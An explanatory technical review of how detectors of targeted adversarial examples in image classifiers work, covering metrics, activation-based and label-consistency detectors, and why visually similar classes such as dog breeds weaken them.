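# Detecting targeted adversarial examples, and why similar classes limit detectors

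## What is a targeted adversarial example, and what does it mean to detect one?

A targeted adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it one particular wrong label. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. For example, an attacker might start with a colour photograph of a cat, which the computer stores as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. The attacker changes each value by at most 8, choosing the changes so that the classifier's output switches from "cat" to "dog". Most people will still call the new picture a cat. A detector is an extra test that tries to identify such pictures and reject them before anyone acts on the label.

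Attackers can do the same to speech recordings, text and malware, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Researchers usually test these attacks on images, partly because pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can change them by small amounts.

### From picture to label

Nearly all the classifiers in this research are neural networks, which pass the picture through a chain of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by weights learned in training, adds offsets, applies a simple non-linear function and hands on a new list. The numbers in these lists are activations, and the whole list at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the chain as

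F(x) = softmax(F_n(… F_2(F_1(x)) …)).

The last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest number. With only two classes and logits of 4 for cat and 3 for dog, the softmax gives 73% cat and 27% dog. An attacker who wants the label "dog" only needs to make the dog score higher than the cat score, by any margin. The final label only identifies the highest-scoring class. Many detectors therefore examine the earlier representations, which contain far more information about how the classifier reached that label.

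In the example, cat is the source class (the true class of the input before anyone alters it) and dog is the target class (the wrong class the attacker wants). The limit of 8 steps out of 255 is the perturbation budget, usually written ε, and it needs a measure of size to mean anything. Two are common:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 under ℓ∞ lets the attacker change every value in the picture, each by about 3% of its range.
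- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them up and take the square root. Many tiny changes and a few big ones can come to the same ℓ2 distance.

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker changes every value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the ℓ2 distance is about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 distance of only 1, but that change is about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget. Results under the two measures are therefore hard to compare, because a budget under one has no exact equivalent under the other.

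People who are looking for these changes can usually see them at 8/255, although they are often described as invisible. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), viewers did poorly on very small perturbations, but they recognised altered images more than half the time from 4/255 upwards, and over 80% of the time at 8/255.

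### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An attacker alters a clean input x, whose true class is y, into x' to fool a classifier f. An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x') ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if f(x') = t, where t is the target class. The targeted version is the older formal statement for deep networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", defines the problem as finding the smallest change r that makes f(x + r) equal a chosen label. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. Targeted attacks are harder, though Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found the added difficulty modest in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

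For a defender, which class is mistaken for which can matter more than the fact that a mistake occurred. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that malware classified as harmless is a disaster, while a harmless program classified as malware may be only a nuisance. Experimenters therefore have to decide which targets to try. Carlini and Wagner use three policies: a random wrong class, the wrong class that is easiest to reach, and the one that is hardest. The random policy is common, but its average result can hide what happens between similar classes. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs of source and target, and only one attacked cat in nine has dog as its target, so the average mostly reflects pairs that look nothing alike.

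### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The conditions above compare f(x') with the true class of the picture before the attack, but researchers have also used other comparisons. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts these comparisons into three types. Let c(x) be the true class of any input x.

- Prediction change: f(x') ≠ f(x). The output differs from the output on the original.
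- Corrupted instance: f(x') ≠ c(x). The output differs from the true class of the original.
- Error region: f(x') ≠ c(x'). The output differs from the true class of the altered input itself.

The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree if the alteration leaves the true class unchanged. The prediction-change definition agrees with them only if the classifier also labeled the original input correctly. Both conditions nearly always hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbation budgets, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat the three definitions as nearly equivalent in practice.

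The two definitions can give very different measures of robustness, though. Diochnos and colleagues consider a toy problem in which an input is a row of on/off switches, and a rule outputs "yes" when every switch on its list is on. Suppose the true rule lists 4 switches and the learned rule lists 100. By their formulas, changing the learned rule's output on a random input takes 50 flips on average, so the rule looks very robust under the prediction-change definition. Reaching an input on which the learned rule is wrong takes at most 5 flips on average. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason. But that definition requires the true class of the altered input, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that such inputs are usually unlabelled.

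In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked 10,000 small test images with a perturbation size of 8/255. The network, which had been trained to withstand such attacks, mislabelled 2,629 of them. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified those images, and 727 no longer fitted their original label by the study's criterion. In 39% of the 727, most of the human viewers chose the same new class as the network, because the picture had come to show that class. This share should not be applied to other networks, because the panel was small and attacks on networks trained to resist them are known to fool people more than attacks on ordinary networks.

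Still, these cases complicate detection research. If the altered cat really does look like a dog, classifying it as a dog is a successful attack under the corrupted-instance definition but a correct answer under the error-region definition. A detector that accepts the picture has arguably made no mistake, but researchers usually count it as an error. This probably happens most often with similar classes.

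### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Almost every detector computes a score s(x) that should be low for clean inputs and high for adversarial ones, and flags x when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, for example, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) train a network to reconstruct each input from its representation, and use the distance between the input and the reconstruction as the score. They set τ at the 95th percentile of the scores of clean validation images, accepting false alarms on 5% of clean images.

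Setting a threshold this way requires no adversarial examples. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for choosing the threshold from n clean calibration scores and a desired false positive rate α. The threshold is the score ranked ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ from the bottom, which is the 4,751st for 5,000 scores and a 5% target. On another 5,000 clean images, the paper's detector had a false positive rate of 5.58%. The rule only works if future clean inputs resemble the calibration set. Severe shifts in the clean images caused too many false alarms, and recalibrating on similarly shifted images brought the rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36%.

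The main measures differ in what they divide by.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | clean inputs the detector flags | all clean inputs |
| Recall, or true positive rate | adversarial inputs the detector flags | all adversarial inputs |
| Undetected rate | attacks that fool the classifier and escape the detector | all attempted attacks |
| Precision | flagged inputs that are adversarial | all flagged inputs |

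Recall is the most quoted measure and the easiest to misread. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) uses the standard wording, defining recall over "all actual adversarial examples", but papers differ on whether that total includes altered inputs that failed to fool the classifier. Suppose an attacker alters 100 cat pictures, and the classifier labels 20 of them "dog" and the other 80 "cat". If all 100 count, a detector that flags only the 80 failed attacks has a recall of 80%, even though it misses every attack that worked. A detector that flags only the 20 successful attacks has a recall of 20%. Qin and colleagues argued that failed attacks don't need to be detected, and proposed the undetected rate, which is the share of attacks that fool the classifier and escape detection. It is 20% for the first detector and zero for the second.

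The undetected rate can be low even with a poor detector if the classifier is hard to fool. On handwritten digits, a simple one-step attack got the target label in only 3% of attempts against Qin and colleagues' capsule network (a design that groups activations into small vectors), so the undetected rate could not have exceeded 3% even without a detector. The stronger Carlini–Wagner attack got the target label 99% of the time, but only 2% of attempts escaped detection, so the detector caught nearly all the successful attacks. Against a conventional network with a simpler redrawing step, the same attack succeeded every time and 47% of attempts escaped detection. Yun and colleagues report separately how often the attack fools the classifier, how often a successful attack then evades the detector, and how often both happen. The last rate also gives a combined score for the classifier and detector,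 called robust accuracy with detection. Their denominator includes only inputs that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, while Qin and colleagues include all inputs.

All of these depend on the chosen threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Because the area includes thresholds that no operator would choose, *NeuroTrace* (2026) also reports recall at a 1% false positive rate and the false positive rate at 95% recall.

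None of these averages would reveal a failure on one pair of classes. For example, a detector might be tested on attacks spread evenly over the 90 source-target pairs of a ten-class problem. If it separates all of them perfectly from clean inputs except cat-to-dog and dog-to-cat, where its scores are no better than chance, its AUROC is still 0.989. Its recall at a 1% false positive rate is about 98%, and it reaches 95% recall with no false positives.

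Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 inputs, the detector flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 1.9% of these 5,090 alarms are real. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would raise precision to only about 9%, and reaching 50% would require a rate below 0.1%. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, the original detector would have a precision of 95%.

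### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker may try to fool only the classifier, unaware that a detector exists. An adaptive attack is designed to fool both. Yun and colleagues tested their detector against untargeted attacks of both kinds, using small colour images, a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate. An attack that used only the classifier's outputs fooled the classifier on about 94% of inputs, but only 2.4% of attempts also got past the detector. The adaptive attack succeeded against both in 77% to 79% of attempts. The two attacks also search in different ways, so knowledge of the detector may not explain the whole gap.

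Carlini and colleagues call defending against the unaware attacker "an absolute bare-minimum". Their reasoning comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the method and keep only a small, replaceable key secret. High recall against standard attacks therefore shows that a detector picks up the traces those attacks happen to leave, but only an adaptive attack tests whether an attacker could avoid leaving them.

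### The datasets

Seven image collections recur in this research:

- MNIST: small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 0 to 9.
- Fashion-MNIST: greyscale images in the same format showing ten kinds of clothing and accessories, among them the easily confused shirt, coat and pullover.
- SVHN: colour crops of house numbers from street photographs, with the ten digits as classes.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck).
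- CIFAR-100: the same number and size of images, but in 100 finer classes.
- Tiny-ImageNet: a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels.
- ImageNet: large photographs in 1,000 classes, more than a hundred of which are breeds of dog.

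## How do detectors use a network's internal activations?

Activation-based detectors work with a trained classifier without changing its weights. They run each input through the network and compute the score s(x) from the activations of one or more layers. Nobody knows in advance how the activations of adversarial inputs will differ from those of clean inputs, so each design relies on a guess about the difference. Four designs from 2017 and 2018 still influence current work: a second network that learns the difference from examples, kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance.

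Researchers have tested them mostly on the same four attacks:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by the same small amount in a single step.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats that step many times at a smaller size.
- DeepFool looks for the nearest class boundary and stops once it has crossed it.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label.

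### A second network

The most direct approach makes no explicit guess about where adversarial inputs land. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to one layer of the classifier. It takes the activations at that layer and outputs one number, p, the estimated probability that the picture is adversarial. To train it, they made one adversarial copy of every training image, froze the classifier's weights and minimised the cross-entropy

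−[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)],

where z is 1 for an adversarial image and 0 for a clean one.

This only works if the perturbations have something in common for the detector network to learn. Metzen and colleagues suggest a geometric reason why they might. Natural images fill only a thin sheet, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel grids. An attack pushes the image slightly off this sheet, towards a nearby class boundary, and the detector network may learn to recognise the directions of these pushes. An attacker who chose irregularly among many possible perturbations would be much harder to catch.

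Metzen and colleagues' detector did well on CIFAR-10 for its time. They tested it on an equal mix of clean and altered images, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Its accuracy exceeded 80% on every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and 90% on every attack that cut it below 10%. The detector worked best when attached to a middle layer for FGSM and BIM, and to a later layer for DeepFool.

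Detectors transferred unevenly from one attack to another. In a second experiment, on ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on FGSM scored 89% on FGSM but only 61% on the ℓ2 version of DeepFool. A detector trained on that version of DeepFool scored 84% on FGSM. On CIFAR-10, though, the detectors trained on DeepFool transferred badly. One ImageNet detector did no better than chance on the weakest ℓ2 version of BIM. Another, trained on larger perturbations of the same type, reached 78% on the same images, so they did contain a detectable signal that the first detector had failed to learn.

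The choice of ImageNet classes also limits what the experiment shows. Metzen and colleagues used only ten classes, partly to save computing time and partly to avoid very similar ones, which would have made the attacker's job too easy. They randomly drew palace, joystick, bee, dugong, cardigan, modem, confectionery, valley, Persian cat and stone wall. The detector scored 85% or more on nearly all the attacks, but this is little evidence of how well it would work on similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. The attacks were also untargeted, so the experiment did not test chosen pairs of classes.

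Metzen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which cut the detector's accuracy to near chance while keeping the classifier's below 30%. After they retrained the detector against such attacks, its accuracy stayed above 70%.

### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the assumption that adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold. If so, an altered cat picture labelled "dog" should land somewhere with few real dogs around it. They measured this in the last hidden layer, where they expected each class to form a simpler shape than it does in pixel space. Write φ(x) for the activations there, and let t be the class that the classifier assigned to x. The density estimate is

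K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

summed over the training images xᵢ of class t. Each stored image contributes up to 1 if it is close to x and almost nothing if it is far away. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the contribution fades.

Suppose the layer had only two activations, and the detector had stored three dog images at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The bandwidth is 1. Two new pictures arrive, both labelled "dog", one with activations (0.5, 0.5) and the other with (2, 2).

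| Stored dog image | Squared distance to near picture | Contribution | Squared distance to far picture | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.607 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.607 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.607 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| Sum K(x) | | 1.820 | | 0.0138 |

The near picture has about 130 times the density of the far one. Feinman and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the density as the score, which gives −0.60 for the near picture and 4.28 for the far one. Any threshold between those scores flags only the far picture. The gap depends heavily on the bandwidth. With σ = 3, the densities become 2.84 and 1.56, less than a factor of two apart.

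This calculation doesn't depend on how the near picture got there, so if an attacker moves a cat picture's activations to (0.5, 0.5), it gets the same score as a real dog picture there. Feinman and colleagues pointed out that an adversarial input can land far from the target class, where density works well, or close to it, either in a pocket well away from the boundary or right beside the boundary. They expected density to struggle with inputs that land very near the target class. In a small test on handwritten digits, they tracked density at each step of BIM. The density under the source class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the label changed.

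To cover the cases that density misses, Feinman and colleagues added a measure of uncertainty. They used dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. They left it on at test time, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the outputs varied. The two measures complemented each other on CIFAR-10. When BIM continued well past the class boundary, uncertainty was higher than for the original image in only 4.0% of cases, but density was lower in 98.8%.

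The density estimate needs only clean training images and a bandwidth. The combined detector also needs adversarial examples, which are used to set the weights in a logistic regression (a formula that converts a weighted sum of the measures into a probability). The combined detector's AUROC over all attacks was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.902 on SVHN and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. In these tests, images with random noise counted as clean, so a detector could not succeed just by flagging anything unusual.

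### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two regions can have the same density but different shapes. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) give an example in which a clean point and an adversarial point have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours. They proposed measuring how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the search radius captures 4 times as many points on a flat sheet and 8 times as many in a solid block. In general, the count grows as rᵐ, where r is the radius and m is the dimension, so m can be calculated from the growth rate.

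Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x. The local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹.

If four neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimated dimension is 1.7. If they lie at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 12.5. The second estimate is higher because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its outer edge, so the neighbours are all about equally far away.

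Adversarial inputs should have higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than clean ones for two reasons. Clean images vary in relatively few ways, but an attacker can change every pixel independently, so the changes can use every dimension of the space. An altered image is also likely to have neighbours from more than one class, and together those neighbours spread over more dimensions than either class does alone. The second reason looks weaker for similar classes. If cats and dogs are already mixed together in a region, clean images in that region also have neighbours from both classes, so their LID should be high too.

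Ma and colleagues computed one LID value per layer by comparing each image with its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean images. They then fitted a logistic regression to clean, randomly noisy and adversarial images, so the detector needs examples of attacks for training. On CIFAR-10, the LID of adversarial images began to stand out only in the last, fully connected layers. The AUROC there was 0.989 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 0.914 for the kernel density detector. For FGSM, LID's AUROC was only 0.824. Ma and colleagues' own adaptive attack failed at least 95.7% of the time, but Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that LID was ineffective against examples made on a different network.

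### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the stored images with one summary per class. They assume that the activations f(x) of each class form a Gaussian cloud, with its own mean μ_c but with a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The covariance matrix records how widely the activations spread in each direction and how they vary together. The score is

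M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the activations' normal spread. A shift of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in a direction where the activations have a variance of 4, but adds 16 where the variance is 0.25. The detector flags an input with a low M(x) because the input is far from every class.

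The theoretical motivation for the shared covariance is that it gives the class probabilities the same form as a softmax layer. Under these assumptions, the probability of class c given f(x) is proportional to exp(w_cᵀf(x) + b_c), where w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c does not depend on the input. The term −½f(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹f(x) also appears in the exponent, but it is the same for every class and cancels out. The Mahalanobis distance keeps this term, so it can reveal that an input is far from every class mean even when the softmax is very confident. A softmax classifier does not have to produce Gaussian activations, so Lee and colleagues checked the idea by assigning each image to its nearest class mean. This was about as accurate as the original classifier.

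The maximum in the formula selects the nearest class mean, regardless of the label the classifier assigned. Suppose an altered cat picture labelled "dog" has a squared distance of 40 from the cat mean and 60 from the dog mean, and clean pictures typically have a squared distance of about 45 from their own class mean. The altered picture's score is −40, which looks normal. It passes because it still resembles a cat. Some other detectors measure the distance to the assigned class, which would expose the mismatch.

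In the last layer, the nearest class mean usually agrees with the classifier's prediction. But Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often gave better scores, so they combined the scores from several layers in a weighted sum, Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x). The method picks the nearest class separately at each layer, so an altered picture can be close to the cat mean in the middle of the network and the dog mean at the end, and still get a normal score throughout. The risk is probably greatest for similar classes. An input moving between two distant means has to pass through a region far from both, but if the means are close together, it may always stay near at least one of them.

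Estimating the means and covariance requires only clean images, but the layer weights α_ℓ come from a logistic regression fitted on adversarial examples. Lee and colleagues also change each input slightly to raise its score, which helped separate normal from abnormal inputs in their tests.

### How the older detectors compared

Lee and colleagues ran three of these methods on the same classifiers. The table gives AUROCs for a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10. In each cell, the first number is for a detector fitted on the attack it had to detect, and the second is for one fitted only on FGSM. The kernel-density detector here also uses the classifier's confidence.

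| Detector | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and confidence | 0.823 → 0.162 | 0.811 → 0.768 | 0.559 → 0.563 |
| LID | 0.963 → 0.954 | 0.885 → 0.719 | 0.822 → 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.996 → 0.989 | 0.916 → 0.781 | 0.958 → 0.939 |

LID scored 0.989 on the Carlini–Wagner attack in its original paper but 0.822 here. Both tests used the same dataset, but the network and the details of the test differed. A detector's published score does not necessarily carry over to another classifier.

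An AUROC of 0.162 is much worse than guessing, and it means the kernel-density detector usually rated BIM images as cleaner than clean ones. Ma and colleagues had seen something similar with a detector based on dropout uncertainty. After training on FGSM, it had an AUROC of 0.027 on a long-running version of BIM. They suggest that this attack pushes images so far past the class boundary that the classifier's answers vary less than on clean images. A detector that has learned to associate attacks with high uncertainty then ranks the clean images as more suspicious than the attacked ones.

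LID can fail in the same way. In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. On CIFAR-100, LID detectors fitted on FGSM had AUROCs of 0.31 and 0.46 against BIM on the two networks, while Mahalanobis scored 0.98 and 0.96. Different detectors also caught different images. A combination of LID, Mahalanobis and a third method had the best AUROC in 22 of the 24 settings, counting one tie. Even so, in one setting they examined closely, some adversarial images scored in the middle of the clean ones.

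Their results also suggest that detection may be harder when many classes are similar. For DeepFool attacks on the same type of network, LID's AUROC fell from 0.886 on CIFAR-10 to 0.699 on CIFAR-100, and Mahalanobis's fell from 0.916 to 0.852. CIFAR-100 has finer classes, but it also has a tenth as many training images per class and a less accurate classifier, so we can't tell from this comparison whether class similarity caused the drop.

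### Following an input through the layers

When a cat picture is altered so that a network classifies it as a dog, its activations usually resemble a cat's in the early layers and a dog's in the later ones. Some detectors try to catch this change. Carrara and colleagues, for example, describe an input at each layer by its distances to a set of class reference points, and train a second network on the resulting sequence of distances.

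Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, use a simpler rule with no second network. At each layer ℓ they average the activations of each class and rescale the average to length 1, which gives a class centre. For a new input they compute s_c, the cosine similarity between its activations and the centre of class c, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They then add up the similarities for each class over the layers,

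S_c = Σ ω_ℓ s_c(ℓ),

and flag the input if the largest S_c falls below a threshold. They leave out the final layers, where the activations cluster so tightly around the class centres that every similarity is high.

Like the Mahalanobis score, this score takes a maximum over all classes and ignores the assigned label. But it takes the maximum after summing over layers, so a single class has to fit the input across the layers. Suppose there are two layers with equal weight, and an altered picture has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the cat centres and 0.3 and 0.9 to the dog centres. Picking the best class at each layer would give an average of 0.9. Averaging within each class gives 0.6 for both, which is below Sun and colleagues' final threshold of 0.6855. If the two classes were more alike, the similarities might be 0.9 and 0.7 for cat and 0.7 and 0.9 for dog. Both averages would then be 0.8,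 and the picture would pass.

Sun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an untargeted, iterated attack and a budget of 8/255. They detected 80.28% of the adversarial images on one network and report a detection accuracy of 82.8% on another. They don't give a false positive rate, so these figures are hard to compare with other results. Computing the class centres requires only clean images, but they used the adversarial images to choose the threshold.

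A follow-up experiment supports the idea that the network's middle layers retain information about the source class. Sun and colleagues used a vote among three middle layers to reclassify the images that the detector had flagged. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 4.91% to 44.17%, though accuracy on clean images fell from 92.03% to 82.77%.

### The dimension of gradients

*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) applies intrinsic dimension to gradients instead of activations. The gradient here is the list of changes to the network's weights that would most quickly increase its error on a given image. According to Razmjoo and colleagues, adversarial images sit in narrow, steep valleys of the error surface, which forces their gradients into fewer directions. They therefore expect the gradients of adversarial images to have a lower dimension, which is compatible with Ma and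 colleagues' prediction that the activations have a higher one.

To test an image, the detector estimates the intrinsic dimension of a reference set of gradients from clean images, then adds the new image's gradient and estimates the dimension again. It flags the image if the new estimate falls below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the values for clean images. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate was 92.7% for DeepFool, 96.4% for FGSM, 98.4% for BIM and 100% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The best competing method in the paper's table reached 77.9% on the Carlini–Wagner attack. On a set of larger photographs, the detection rate ranged from 85.4% to 95.3%.

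These detection rates are less impressive than they look, because cutting off both tails at the 10th and 90th percentiles flags about 20% of clean images by design. Many other tests allow 5%. Razmjoo and colleagues report only the detection rate.

A more serious problem is that the algorithm, as written, needs the true label of the image it is testing. Razmjoo and colleagues use the last layer, where the gradient of the usual training loss is (p − e_y)hᵀ. The vector p holds the softmax probabilities, e_y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and h holds the activations that feed into the layer. When the classifier is confident and right, p is almost equal to e_y and the gradient is close to zero. When an attack has fooled it, p is concentrated on the wrong class and the gradient is large. The true label therefore already reveals much about whether the image is adversarial, and a deployed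 detector would not have it. If the detector used the assigned label instead, a confidently misclassified image would have a small gradient, just like a clean one, so the reported rates might not hold. Razmjoo and colleagues also tested mostly non-adaptive attacks.

### Recent comparisons

The tables in *GradID* leave out kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis, so they do not show whether the newer method beats these older ones. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method directly with LID and Mahalanobis, but not with kernel density or trained detector networks. The framework uses one method for several tasks, including identifying text written by language models and detecting adversarial images.

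The method refines the Mahalanobis detector. It still takes the smallest distance to any class, so it does not use the assigned label. But each class gets its own covariance matrix, which combines a structure common to all classes with adjustments for that class. The estimates also discount outlying images or individual activations, so that a few bad training examples cannot distort them.

On CIFAR-10, this detector matched or beat the older detectors against FGSM and BIM. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than the plain Mahalanobis detector from 2018 against the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool. Zhang and colleagues think the likely reason is that the covariance estimates become unstable with so many classes and dimensions. This is plausible because a covariance matrix for 512 activations has 131,328 separate entries, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. A single matrix shared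 by all classes can be estimated from all 50,000 images. Zhang and colleagues compress the activations to fewer dimensions before estimating the covariances, but apparently this did not make the estimates stable enough.

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes is a particular obstacle for similar classes, because two classes with nearby means may still differ in how their activations spread, and a shared matrix cannot represent that difference. A separate matrix for each class can, but this approach needs far more images per class, and datasets with many fine-grained classes often have few images of each.

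## How do detectors check whether an input fits the class it was given?

A targeted attack changes the label but only slightly changes the picture. After an attack limited to 8/255, the cat picture is labelled "dog" but still shows a cat's ears, fur and pose. A detector can therefore compare the picture with what the label "dog" implies. The Mahalanobis detector doesn't make this comparison, but kernel density and Qin and colleagues' capsule network do. The capsule network reconstructs the input from the activations of the winning class.

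The comparison only works if the two labels describe images that look different, as "cat" and "dog" do. Siberian huskies and malamutes, two of the ImageNet dog breeds, look almost the same, so a husky that an attacker has relabelled as a malamute may fit its new label quite well.

### Adding noise and watching the scores

Random noise hardly changes a classifier's scores for a real dog picture. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) found that the same noise partly undoes an attack. If a cat picture has been altered so that the classifier labels it "dog", adding noise raises its cat score relative to its dog score, although usually not by enough to restore the label "cat".

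Their explanation is that the altered picture is still surrounded by pictures of cats. At 8/255, its distance to the original picture was about 7.5% of its distance to any other image in the dataset, so a random step tends to lead back towards the source class. They also found that adversarial images were, on average, slightly farther from the nearest class boundary than clean ones, and so ruled out the simpler explanation that adversarial images are sensitive to noise because they are right beside a boundary.

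The test measures this drift separately for each pair of classes. Let y be the assigned label, z some other class, f_y(x) the logit for class y, and η the random noise. The drift towards z is

g_{y,z}(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)].

The detector averages this over many random draws of η. Some pairs of classes drift more than others even on clean pictures, so the detector subtracts the mean drift of clean pictures of class y and divides by the standard deviation of that drift. It flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold τ_{y,z} for any class z. Its estimate of the source class is the z whose result exceeds the threshold by the most.

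Suppose an altered cat picture has logits of 9 for dog and 6 for cat, and adding noise changes the average logits to 8 and 7. The gap shrinks from 3 to 1, so the drift towards cat is 2. If clean dog pictures drift towards cat by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised drift is (2 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 3.6, and a detector with a threshold of 3 would flag the picture.

Now suppose the picture is a husky labelled "malamute", with the same drift of 2. If noise often pushes clean malamutes towards "husky" and back, the standard deviation of their drift might be 1.5. The standardised drift is 1.2, so the picture passes. The test fails here because clean pictures drift about as much as altered ones. Similar classes do not always cause this problem. If two classes only have similar weights in the last layer, the drift shrinks for clean and altered pictures alike, and standardisation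 cancels the effect.

Roth and colleagues tested mainly against PGD (projected gradient descent), which is BIM with a random starting point. They limited the perturbation to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Attack | Dataset and classifier | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| PGD | ImageNet, five networks | 99.6–99.9% | 0.3–1.9% |
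| Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| Adaptive | CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 71.4% | 4.5% |

These rates are averages over all pairs of classes.

More than a quarter of the altered images evaded the test in Roth and colleagues' own adaptive evaluation, although they concluded that even an attacker who knew about the test could not evade it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) rejects the test's premise, calling it a "common misconception" that the peculiarities of standard attacks can reveal all adversarial examples. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a stronger adaptive attack exposed flaws in the test when the attacker had full access to the system.

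### Comparing directions of change

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, look at how a picture's activations respond to a small push towards or away from a class. Two similar dog pictures should respond in much the same way. An altered cat picture labelled "dog" may not. The detector works as follows:

1. Classify the input and note its four most likely classes.
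2. Make a copy with random changes to at most three pixels.
3. Find the most similar clean picture with the same assigned label in a reference collection.
4. For each of the four classes, change all three pictures very slightly along the gradient for that class, and record the direction in which the activations move.
5. Compare these directions between the input and the copy, the input and the neighbour, and the copy and the neighbour.

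This gives 12 similarities for each layer. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then labels the input clean or adversarial. Wu and colleagues trained the forest on examples of both.

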